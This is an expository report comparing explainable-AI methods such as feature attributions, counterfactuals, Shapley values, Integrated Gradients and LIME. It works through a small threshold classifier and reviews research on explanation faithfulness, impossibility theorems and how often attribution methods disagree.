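# Comparing explanation methods for AI models within and across types of explanation

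## What question does an explanation answer?

A machine-learning model is a function that takes an input, such as a loan application or a photograph, and returns an output, such as a decision, a label or a probability. The items in the input (income, age, the brightness of one pixel) are its features. A training procedure fits the function to data, and a large neural network has so many parameters that a person can learn almost nothing about why one applicant was refused by inspecting them. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to explain such outputs. Much of its work is local, meaning that it concerns one output for one input, and post hoc, meaning that it starts from a model that is already trained.

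Some explanation methods return a list of numbers, while others return a changed input or an if-then rule. Anyone comparing them to decide which is better therefore first has to check whether they answer the same question.

### Five forms of answer

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) sorts methods by the kind of explanation they return. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists much the same types: feature importances, counterfactuals, rules, examples and concepts.

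A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. For a refused loan, the numbers might be −0.5 for debts, −0.3 for income and +0.1 for years in current job. On images, software draws the numbers over the picture as a saliency map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that attribution only splits a single prediction into per-feature contributions, while the term "explanation" also covers all the other forms.

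A counterfactual explanation is a version of the input, usually changed as little as possible, for which the model gives a different output. In an example from Bodria and colleagues, a model labels the film review "The movie is not that bad" as positive, and removing "not" changes the label to negative.

A rule states conditions under which the model gives a certain output. For example, a rule might state that anyone educated no further than college gets the prediction "earns at most 50,000". Rules can serve more than one purpose. *ReasonX* (2026) describes a system that produces factual rules, which cover the case at hand, and contrastive rules, which describe cases where the output would differ.

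Example-based explanations return other inputs, such as earlier cases that resemble the present one, prototypes of a class, or the training examples that most influenced the output. A doctor who asks why a model labeled a scan "malignant" might receive three earlier scans with the same label.

A concept-based explanation uses human-readable concepts, such as work experience, instead of raw pixels or words. A standard example is the question of how sensitive the output "zebra" is to stripes. This type fits a little awkwardly with the others because it is defined by its vocabulary rather than by the question it answers. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) treats concept attribution as an extension of feature attribution to variables that the data do not contain explicitly. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026)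 uses the same vocabulary for quite different questions, namely which minimal set of concepts a correct classification needs and which concepts change the prediction when erased.

The five forms also do not cover every type of explanation. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) treats justifications in ordinary language as a separate family and warns that many of them do not reflect the model's internal decision process.

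### Explanations as queries

The link between a form of explanation and the question it answers can be stated exactly. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal that lets a machine accept or reject papers. When a rejected author asks why, the editor could describe a change to the paper, saying that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have got it accepted. The editor could instead name features that were together enough for rejection, whatever else the paper contained, such as having more than 10 pages and type smaller than 11 points. Or the editor could give a proportion, saying that the journal accepts only 1 in 20 of the papers that cite nothing from it.

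Barceló and colleagues treat each explanation as the answer to an *explainability query*, a question about a model and a particular input. They define their queries for models whose features and output are all 0 or 1. "Minimum change required" asks whether flipping at most k features changes the output. A "sufficient reason" is a subset of the input's feature values that guarantees the output whatever values the other features take. The query asks for one with at most k features. "Counting completions" fixes some of the features and counts the ways of filling in the rest that give output 1. Divided by the total number of completions, that count is the probability of output 1 when each free feature is set by an independent fair coin toss.

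Which models are easy to explain depends on the query. For a simple linear classifier, an efficient algorithm finds the smallest sufficient reason. For a class of decision diagrams that includes decision trees, the same task is NP-complete, so no efficient general algorithm exists unless the central conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. Counting completions, however, is hard for the linear classifier and easy for the decision diagrams.

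In this report, a *query* is the question about a model that an explanation answers. A *query class* is a group of queries whose answers have the same form. Most of the literature calls this an "explanation type".

In *EXPLAINER*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) turn the idea into a working language. A user defines what would count as an explanation, much as one writes a database query, and a solver checks or searches for it. The language can test whether every completion of a partly specified input gets output 1, and whether every completion gets output 0. It can also test whether one partial input is contained in another and compare how many features they specify. Arenas and colleagues use these operations to define minimal sufficient reasons (which they call abductive explanations), contrastive explanations, minimum changes and several other notions. An earlier language, FOIL, could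 not compare sizes, and they prove that no FOIL formula can pick out the smallest sufficient reasons, even for decision trees. Every notion on their list returns a full or partial input rather than a score for each feature, so the list covers counterfactuals and sufficient reasons in the same terms but omits attribution scores.

The wording of a question does not reliably show which query class it belongs to. *TalkToModel* (2022) describes a system that lets people question a model in conversation. The system computes counterfactuals when asked how an input should change to get a different prediction, but returns feature importances when asked why an input did not get a certain prediction. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) instead treats counterfactuals as the answer to "why not" questions. It also identifies five fundamentally different types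 of counterfactual, some about a single input and some about the system's overall reasoning, so two methods in one query class may still answer different questions.

### One classifier, several correct answers

A classifier small enough to check by hand shows how far correct answers can diverge. It comes from Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*. There are three features, a, b and c, each 0 or 1, and the model outputs 1 when

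0.4a + 0.1b + 0.1c ≥ 0.5

and 0 otherwise. The input to explain is a = b = c = 1. The weighted sum is 0.6, so the output is 1.

The simplest attribution method sets one feature at a time to 0, leaves the other two unchanged, and records the drop in the output. Without a, the sum falls to 0.2 and the output to 0, so a scores 1. Without b, the sum is 0.5, which still meets the threshold, so b scores 0. The same goes for c, so the attribution is (1, 0, 0).

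A counterfactual method looks for sets of changes that flip the output and include no unnecessary change. Setting a to 0 is one answer. Setting both b and c to 0 is another, because the sum is then 0.4 and setting only one of them to 0 does not flip the output. These are the only two answers, because every other combination that flips the output includes a, and setting a to 0 is enough alone.

So the attribution gives b a score of 0, yet one of the two counterfactuals includes it. Both explanations are correct, because the score measures the effect of changing b while c stays at 1, whereas the counterfactual changes both b and c. The phrase "the importance of b" is misleading because it suggests one quantity when there are at least two.

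Other queries, several of them from Barceló and colleagues and from Arenas and colleagues, give further pictures of the same output.

| Query about the output at a = b = c = 1 | Answer |
|---|---|
| How far does the output drop when a, b or c alone goes to 0? | 1, 0, 0 |
| Which changes flip the output, with none to spare? | a; b and c together |
| What is the smallest number of changes that flips it? | one (a) |
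| Which minimal sets of values guarantee the output? | a and b; a and c |
| Which features are in all of those sets? | a |
| Which features are in at least one of them? | a, b and c |
| Of the four inputs that share one value, how many get output 1? | 3 with a = 1; 2 with b = 1; 2 with c = 1 |

The model outputs 1 exactly when a is 1 and at least one of b and c is 1, and every line of the table follows from this rule. A rule over three features is short enough to print in full, but a rule over thousands usually isn't, so each query gives only a partial view. For the third line, a tool that reports only the nearest counterfactual would return "change a" and seem to confirm the attribution, while a tool that reports all the minimal counterfactuals would seem to contradict it, even though the model is the same.

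### Agreement, faithfulness and usefulness

Someone comparing two explanations may want to know whether they agree, whether either is faithful to the model, or whether either is useful to a reader. Researchers often treat these as one question, but the answers can differ.

Agreement is the easiest evidence to measure, because it needs only the two explanations, but it is also the weakest. *Order in the Court* (2021) points out that, without an external standard, a correlation between two feature rankings shows only whether they are similar. It advises practitioners to stop using agreement as a form of evaluation, since more than one ranking may be faithful to the same model. In the small classifier, for example, two correct explanations disagree about b. Two methods can also share a flaw and agree on a wrong answer.

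Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, not how convincing it looks. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that one can judge accuracy only against a definite claim, and that the usual forms of explanation leave that claim unspecified. Suppose an explanation of the classifier's output names only a. It is correct if it means that the output depends on a (necessity), but false if it means that a is enough to produce the output (sufficiency), because a = 1 with b = c = 0 gives 0. Shanklin and colleagues show that three published measures of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that searching for the one correct measure will not resolve this, and that evaluators have to justify their choice of claim by how people will use the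 explanation. Their argument covers only attributions and lists of selected features, though they think a similar analysis may extend to counterfactuals.

An explanation can look right without being faithful to the model. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration set out separate criteria for explanations in medical imaging. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what a human expert would point to, and fidelity is how well it matches the model's internal mechanisms. A heatmap that highlights the lesion is plausible, but it may misrepresent a model that relied on something else in the image. A third criterion, consistency, is whether the explanation stays stable when the input changes slightly, such as when the image is rotated. It does not refer to agreement between methods. In a case study on synthetic mammograms, they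 measured these three criteria but not the fourth, the explanation's effect on the user's performance.

An explanation that scores well on faithfulness may not help people. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) compared the faithfulness scores of attribution methods with how much the methods helped people, and found that the scores predicted this poorly. The gap between faithfulness and usefulness depends partly on how faithfulness is defined. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation is one that helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs, which makes one kind of usefulness part of faithfulness. This definition leaves out other kinds of usefulness. For example, an explanation might help an auditor predict a lending model's decisions but give a refused applicant no idea what to do next.

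### The case against ranking different classes together

Some researchers would compare explanation methods only when they answer the same type of question. In *When a CBR in Hand is Better than Twins in the Bush*, Ahmed, Barua and colleagues (2022) hold that methods that answer "Why not something else?" "cannot be included in the same category" as feature attributions. They see a benefit in comparing only methods that produce the same kind of output, and their own study covers only two popular attribution methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME perturbs the input many times and fits a linear model to the nearby outputs. SHAP divides the output among the features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory. Both produce numbers that should add up to the model's prediction, which an evaluator can check. On 158,147 test flights, for a model that predicted take-off delays, SHAP's numbers reproduced the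 prediction almost exactly, while LIME's missed it by 8.62 minutes on average.

That check can't be run on a counterfactual because it has nothing to add up. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) similarly argues, more generally, that it is unreasonable to evaluate all methods with universal metrics because different methods can serve different goals.

The objection is serious, but Ahmed and colleagues assert the boundary without testing it. Their results also suggest that comparisons within the boundary have limits. They compared the SHAP and LIME feature rankings with the ranking from a second, more accurate model, which predicted each delay from the three most similar flights. On the full test set, the two methods scored 0.81 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match, even though they differed widely on the sums. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that these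 results cannot establish that either attribution is valid.

Mothilal and colleagues argue instead that attributions and counterfactuals need not be kept separate, because both bear on whether a feature caused the output. They add that one can use counterfactuals to check an attribution or to derive importance scores. The two camps disagree about whether any measure applies to both forms without changing what either explanation means. If scoring "change b and c together" against (1, 0, 0) requires first turning it into three numbers, the conversion loses the information that the two changes go together. If researchers can instead test both explanations directly against the model, for instance by measuring how well a person given each one predicts the model's next output, they can compare them despite the difference in form and find out by experiment which does better.

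## When do two attribution methods answer the same question?

Feature attribution methods all assign one number to each feature, so their results can be compared without conversion, but the methods may still answer different questions. Take a model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. Relative to the input (0, 0), where the output is 0, both features have changed, and changing either one alone would leave the output at 0, so each gets a credit of 1/2. Relative to (1, 0), where the output is also 0, only x₂ has changed, so it gets all the credit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses this example to show that two attributions can differ without either being wrong.

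### The five choices behind an attribution

The same survey traces such differences to five choices: a value function, a reference, a path, a perturbation distribution and a conservation rule. Every method requires at least one of these choices but never all five, and users often don't see which option the software uses.

The **value function** decides what it means for a feature to be absent. To measure what income contributed to a decision, a method needs to know what the model would have done without income, and most models can't run on an input with a blank in it. A value function v(S) gives an output for every subset S of the features, treating those in S as known and the rest, R, as absent. There are two main versions:

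- marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]
- conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

The marginal and conditional versions both keep the known features at their actual values x_S and average the model's output over possible values of the others. The marginal version draws those values from the whole data set, while the conditional version draws them only from cases that share the known values. If the features are statistically independent, both versions draw from the same distribution, so the two formulas coincide for every model. If the features depend on each other, the formulas usually differ, although they still coincide for some models, such as one with a constant output.

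Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, and in the data the two features are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. At (1, 1) the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so SHAP has to divide the difference of 1/2 between the features. The marginal version gives all of it to x₁. The conditional version gives 1/4 to each, because learning that x₂ = 1 reveals that x₁ = 1. The conditional version therefore credits a feature that the model never reads, while the marginal version has to run the model on inputs such as (1, 0) that never occur. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a dispute over which problem is worse. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the marginal version for almost all uses because the conditional one mixes up association and causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management because a model's behavior on impossible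 inputs can distort the credit. TreeSHAP, a fast form of SHAP for decision trees, offers both options, so two analysts can run it on the same model and answer different questions.

The **reference** is the input, or distribution of inputs, with which the method compares the prediction. It matters a great deal for Integrated Gradients (IG), which moves in a straight line from a reference x′ to the actual input x and adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature on the way:

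IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

If x′ is an all-black image, every black pixel in x has x_i = x′_i and scores 0, even if the model relies on the pixel being black.

The **path** is the route from the reference to the input. The total credit depends only on the two endpoints, but how it is divided among the features depends on the route. For x₁x₂, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives (1/2, 1/2). A route that raises x₁ first and x₂ second gives (0, 1), because the output changes only while x₂ rises. IG uses the straight line, while SHAP with a single reference averages over all the routes that switch features one at a time. Both methods give (1/2, 1/2) for x₁x₂, but for x₁x₂² SHAP still gives (1/2, 1/2) and IG gives (1/3, 2/3). They differ because squaring changes x₂ only between 0 and 1, and only IG uses those intermediate values.

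The **perturbation distribution** determines which altered inputs count and how much weight each one gets. LIME and KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, both fit a linear model to the outputs for altered inputs, but they differ in this distribution. KernelSHAP weights the combinations of switched-off features so that the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values. LIME usually gives less weight to inputs farther from the original, and its coefficients generally aren't Shapley values.

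The **conservation rule** applies to methods that work backward through a neural network, chiefly layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the output score and passes it back one layer at a time, keeping the total constant. Under the basic rule, each unit receives a share in proportion to its contribution. If two units contributed 3 and 1 to a unit that now holds a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2. Other rules favor positive contributions, which changes the shares but not the total. LRP therefore depends on how the network is wired, whereas SHAP and IG depend only on the function the network computes. This difference disappears in special cases. In a ReLU network (one whose units turn negative values into 0) without constant bias terms, applying a common LRP rule to every layer gives each feature a score equal to its value times the gradient, which is a one-step approximation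 of IG with an all-zero reference.

### Shapley values for the three-feature classifier

The previous section's classifier outputs 1 when a is 1 and at least one of b and c is 1. Removing one feature at a time from the input a = b = c = 1 gave attributions of (1, 0, 0) for a, b and c.

The Shapley method adds features instead. It starts at the reference a = b = c = 0, where the output is 0, then switches the features to 1 one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in output. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all six possible orders of the three features.

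| Order of arrival | Credit to a | Credit to b | Credit to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a, c, b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b, a, c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

When a arrives first, the output stays at 0 until b or c joins it, so the second arrival gets the credit. In the other four orders the output changes when a arrives. For d features, one can group the orders by the set S of features that arrive before feature i, which gives the general formula:

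φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: the credits add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal credit, a feature that never changes anything gets 0, and the credits for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the credits for each. Computing the credits exactly requires v(S) for all 2^d subsets, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so most software estimates them by sampling.

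The difference between (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) and (1, 0, 0) has nothing to do with the reference or with sampling, because both calculations use zeros and both are exact. It comes from interactions. For features that are 0 or 1, the classifier's output can be written as

f = ab + ac − abc

where the last term prevents double counting when b and c are both 1. No term contains a single feature, so everything the model does is an interaction. The Shapley value divides each term equally among its features. Feature a gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and b gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, as does c. Setting a feature to 0, by contrast, wipes out every term that contains it, so one-at-a-time removal counts those terms in full. This gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for a and 1 − 1 = 0 for b and for c.

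A third convention credits a feature only with the effect it has alone, starting from the reference, which here gives (0, 0, 0). *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) calls these three conventions full effects (removal), partial effects (Shapley) and pure effects (alone). The choice among them is easy to overlook because the full effects happen to sum to 1 in this example, as the Shapley values must. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), though, the full effects are both 1, so they sum to twice the output.

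### Eight methods as local approximations

Another way to compare attribution methods is to treat each as a simple model that imitates the complicated one near the input. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that eight popular methods fit this description. Each one looks for the linear model g that minimizes an average error,

g* = argmin_g E_ξ [ ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) ]

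where ξ is random noise that turns x into nearby inputs and ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g on those inputs. The methods differ only in the noise, which defines the neighborhood, and in whether g has to match the outputs of f or its gradients.

| Method | How it generates nearby inputs | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | adds Gaussian noise | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | adds Gaussian noise | gradients |
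| Vanilla Gradients | adds Gaussian noise that shrinks toward zero | gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | scales the whole input by a random number from 0 to 1 | gradients |
| Gradient × Input | scales the whole input by a number approaching 1 | gradients |
| LIME | switches features off, with weights from an exponential kernel | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | switches features off, with weights from the Shapley kernel | outputs |
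| Occlusion | singles out one feature at a time | outputs |

The three-feature classifier shows how much the neighborhood matters. Occlusion gives (1, 0, 0) and KernelSHAP gives (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). A linear fit that weights all eight possible inputs equally gives (3/4, 1/4, 1/4), which doesn't sum to the output. Each result is the best solution to a different fitting problem for the same model.

From this view Han and colleagues derive what they call a no free lunch theorem. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case error that any model in the simple class G can achieve over the whole input space. Then for any explanation from G, however accurate in its own neighborhood, there is another neighborhood where its maximum error is at least d(f, G). This follows directly because no explanation from G can have a smaller worst-case error over the whole input space than the best member of G. The bad neighborhood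 may not be one that anybody cares about, and the theorem is trivial when f itself belongs to G, because d(f, G) is then 0. But it does mean that it's futile to look for the best attribution method without specifying a neighborhood.

Han and colleagues propose that a method should recover the model exactly if f belongs to G. Consider the linear model f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5). Vanilla Gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights, (3, 1). The other five methods return the weights multiplied by the input, (3, 5), which reverses the ranking of the two features, so they fail this test on continuous data. The failure seems less serious than it sounds, because a user might want either answer. The values 3 and 1 are the effects of a one-unit change in each feature, while 3 and 5 are the features' contributions relative to zero. Han and colleagues also show that a small change to the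 error function makes IG return the weights.

Their experiments also show that the choice of perturbation largely determines which methods score best. On a neural network that predicts life expectancy from World Health Organization data, they perturbed the features that each method had ranked as least important and measured how far the prediction moved, which should be very little if the ranking is good. When they replaced the features with zeros, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, IG and Gradient × Input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best.

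The framework doesn't cover Grad-CAM, which produces saliency maps from a network's later layers, or DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP.

### The impossibility result

Even a user who knows which attribution the software computed may draw the wrong conclusion from it. One clinical-trial analysis took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured survival benefit. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked when such an inference works. In their setup, a user sees the attribution for an input x and has to decide between two hypotheses about how the model's output behaves as feature j moves within a distance δ of its current value. For example, the user might have to decide whether the output rises or falls, or whether it changes or stays flat.

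The theorem has four conditions:

- The attribution method is *complete*: its numbers sum to f(x) minus the average output over the reference distribution.
- The method is *linear*, in a narrow sense: if the model is a sum of separate one-feature functions, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.
- Feature j can take a continuous range of values that extends beyond the neighborhood x_j ± δ, and within that range the reference distribution puts some probability outside the neighborhood.
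- The class of possible models is rich enough. It has to include every function that follows either hypothesis inside the neighborhood, whatever the other features do, and consists of two linear pieces outside it.

SHAP and IG meet the first two conditions. Moderately large ReLU networks meet the last one if the hypotheses are piecewise linear. Under these conditions, the sensitivity and specificity of a test that relies only on the attribution cannot sum to more than 1. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Each is measured on the model that makes it lowest. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is why Bilodeau and colleagues describe the result as no better than random guessing.

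An example with one feature shows why. Let the input be x = 1 and the reference be 0, so completeness requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0). One model is f(x) = x. Another rises from 0 to 1.2 as x goes from 0 to 0.8, then falls with slope −1, so it passes through 1 at x = 1. The attribution is 1 for both models. But increasing x raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, so a user who wants a higher output can't tell from the attribution whether to raise or lower x. The general proof extends this to many features by keeping the model's behavior near x fixed and changing it far away until the attribution takes any chosen value.

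The theorem covers only complete and linear methods, and it concerns what users can infer about a model, not whether methods agree. In the one-feature example, every complete method returns the same number, yet that number is useless for the question. Surveys sometimes state the result too broadly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, for example, describes it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of intuitive properties, so that disagreement among methods is unavoidable.

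The theorem's conditions do not cover every case. If users know that the model is linear, most attribution methods identify it correctly. If users ask only about a sufficiently small change, the plain gradient has perfect sensitivity and specificity. Complete and linear methods can still fail on that question because they depend on the model's behavior at the distant reference. The theorem also does not apply to the three-feature classifier, because its features take only two values.

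The theorem is also a worst-case result, and real networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues address this possibility with a proof and an experiment. For a simple family of curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution, they prove that under certain reference distributions the sign of a complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope at x = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets and used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. SHAP and IG came close to random guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images all the methods were comparable to guessing.

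They propose deciding what one wants to know, then running the model many times on altered inputs to find out. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) later reached the compatible conclusion that a local explanation gives no tangible information about a model unless one can also assume that the model is simple or robust. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) has a similar name but proves a different result, that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear (roughly, when some can be predicted from others).

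### Looking for regions where methods agree

If interactions and dependent features cause attributions to differ, one response is to look for parts of the input space where both are weak, as GRANITE does. GRANITE describes attributions along four dimensions from *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024): how a method masks absent features, which behavior of the model it explains (one prediction, the variance of predictions, or overall performance), how it credits interactions, and whether it scores single features or groups.

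Herbinger and colleagues say that two explanations disagree only if they address the same behavior and the same kind of influence, but differ because of masking or how they credit interactions. By this definition, a SHAP value for one loan decision and an importance score for the whole model can't disagree, because they describe different things.

Herbinger and colleagues illustrate both sources of disagreement with the model f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄, where X₂ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The first source is how methods treat interactions. Across all the data, the pure effect of X₁ is 0 because the positive and negative slopes cancel, while its full effect is 3x₁x₂. Among cases with X₂ = 1, both effects are 3x₁. The second source is masking, which affects X₄ because X₄ tends to follow X₃. Conditional masking gives X₄ some credit for X₃'s contribution and marginal masking doesn't, but the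 difference disappears when X₃ is held constant. Herbinger and colleagues prove that these patterns hold in general. With the same masking, two attributions differ only by a weighted sum of interactions, and with the same treatment of interactions, local attributions differ only through the gap between the conditional and marginal distributions.

GRANITE finds the regions by growing a decision tree. It tries up to 40 cut points on each feature, keeps the cut that most reduces the total disagreement between two chosen explanations, and repeats the search in each resulting region until it reaches a depth limit or the region is too small. It then removes cuts that achieved little. Herbinger and colleagues tested it with three kinds of model on hourly bicycle rentals from 2011 and 2012. One cut left 26–30% of the original disagreement between full and pure effects on individual predictions, and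 three levels of cuts left 3–4%. Between marginal and conditional masking, 11–16% of the disagreement remained after three levels. The regions also made sense, with a cut between working days and other days separating a rush-hour pattern from an afternoon one. A single global curve for the hour of day had blurred the two together.

These percentages show that the search achieves its objective on new data, but not that the explanations are more faithful, since the algorithm optimizes agreement. Restricting the region also changes the question, because the input is now compared only with other cases in that region. In the three-feature classifier, a tree that splits on a and then on c removes every interaction. The input a = b = c = 1 falls in the region where a = c = 1, and there the output is always 1. When the reference values come from that region, full, partial and pure effects all become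 (0, 0, 0). The methods agree perfectly, but the scores are uninformative. The useful information is in the region's definition, "a = 1 and c = 1", which is one of the two minimal sets of values that guarantee the output. A region can therefore work as a rule explanation, but a user who reads only the scores inside it would miss the rule.

Regions also help less when effects vary smoothly, because the tree may then need many of them. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that full agreement can require so many splits that the result becomes hard to interpret.

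### Investigating a disagreement

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a four-step check before anyone draws conclusions from two conflicting attributions.

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output and use the same features. If both methods explain the three-feature classifier's weighted sum, 0.4a + 0.1b + 0.1c, instead of its final decision, removal and Shapley both return (0.4, 0.1, 0.1), and the conflict disappears. On images, a score for a pixel and a score for a region aren't comparable either.
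2. Compare the value functions and the references. If one method uses marginal masking and the other conditional, or one compares with zeros and the other with the average case, the difference may reflect only those settings.
3. Estimate the approximation error by running each method again with a larger budget, such as more samples for KernelSHAP or more steps for IG. If one method gives a different ranking on each run with identical settings, the problem is instability in that method.
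4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three checks find no mismatch.

The four steps don't check how each method treats interactions between features. Removal and Shapley pass all three checks on the classifier's final decision because they explain the same output with the same features, use the same zero reference, and are both exact. An analyst following the protocol would therefore report a substantive disagreement between (1, 0, 0) and (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), although the two attributions differ only in how they divide ab + ac − abc. The survey's own general principle is stricter because it also requires the same path and perturbation distribution, and Herbinger and colleagues' definition explicitly includes the treatment of interactions. An analyst who uses the four steps should add a check for this to the second step.

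## How often do attribution methods agree?

Two attributions of the same output can differ because their methods use different references, mask features differently or divide credit for interactions differently. How much this matters depends on how often popular methods identify different features as important. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked data scientists what they count as disagreement, turned the answers into metrics and applied them to six methods. They then surveyed practitioners about what they do when two explanations conflict.

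### What practitioners count as disagreement

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work at three US companies in technology and financial services. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers recruited participants through the companies' explainable-AI groups and mailing lists, so these figures describe heavy users of explanations and may not hold for data scientists in general.

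The interviewees looked mainly at the top of each list. For 21 of them, the most critical thing was which features ranked highest, usually the first five to ten. Nineteen checked whether each top feature pushed the prediction up or down, 18 checked the order of the top features, and 16 checked the order of particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score. One participant had seen two explanations of the same loan denial, one in which a bankruptcy contributed to the denial and one in which the bankruptcy made denial less likely, and would trust the prediction only with the first. People who judge a model this way may accept a bad model because of a wrong explanation.

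Almost nobody compared the raw importance values. Twenty-four of the 25 said that values from different methods are not directly comparable, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of a total. A score of 0.4 from one method and 0.2 from the other therefore does not by itself mean that the methods disagree.

### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues derived six metrics from these answers, using only the ranks and signs of the scores. Suppose one method ranks the top three features for a loan decision as income (+), debt (−) and age (+), while another ranks them as income (+), age (+) and debt (+).

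| Metric | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top k features that appear in both lists | 3/3 |
| Sign agreement | share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | share that appear in both lists at the same position | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same position and the same sign | 1/3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order | 2/3 |
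| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |

The first four metrics use the top k features, here with k = 3. The last two apply to any set of features the user selects, here the same three. The same pair of explanations can agree perfectly or by only a third, depending on the metric. Krishna and colleagues also tried a less strict version of rank agreement that gives partial credit to features whose ranks are close. It gives 7/9 in the example, because debt and age are each only one place apart, and it showed somewhat more agreement on real data too.

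The metrics also differ in how much unrelated rankings agree by chance. With seven features and k = 5, two random rankings share 71% (5/7) of their top features on average, but put only 14% (1/7) of them at the same position. Krishna and colleagues call a disagreement non-trivial when any of the first five metrics falls below 75%. That threshold counts a rank agreement of 50% as non-trivial disagreement, though it is far above chance, but not a feature agreement of 76%, which is barely above chance.

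Because rank correlation ignores the raw values, it can also miss disagreements. For the three-feature classifier, removal gave (1, 0, 0) and Shapley values gave (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). Both rank a first and tie b with c, so their rank correlation is 1, even though only the Shapley attribution gives b and c any credit.

### Tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues applied the metrics to LIME, KernelSHAP, Vanilla Gradients, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients (IG) and SmoothGrad. They used two tabular data sets, COMPAS (seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants) and German Credit (20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants), as well as one data set of sentences from news articles and one of photographs. For methods that rely on sampling, they either increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much or used far more samples than earlier work recommended,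 so sampling error probably explains little of the disagreement.

On COMPAS, agreement between methods varied widely. For a neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants, meaning that features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. Vanilla Gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with IG, but agreement across these two pairs was much weaker. Han and colleagues' theory predicts this split, because the first two methods return a linear model's weights and the last two multiply those weights by the input. At least part of the measured disagreement therefore arises because the methods measure different things.

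The methods disagreed about as much or more on German Credit as on COMPAS, and about as much or more for neural networks as for logistic regression. Chance accounts for some of the difference between the data sets, because the expected rank agreement of two random rankings falls from 1/7 with COMPAS's seven features to 1/20 with German Credit's 20. Krishna and colleagues saw no drastic change overall when they added data sets with 54 and 128 features, but on the largest, LIME and KernelSHAP had substantially lower rank correlations with the other methods.

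The methods agreed less on text. Each word counted as a feature, and k was 11, about a quarter of the words in an average sentence. For most pairs of methods, rank agreement was below 0.1. The average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.273 for LIME and 0.113 for KernelSHAP. Some pairs still had many of their top words in common. Feature agreement between Vanilla Gradients and Gradient × Input was 0.61, compared with about 0.25 for random rankings.

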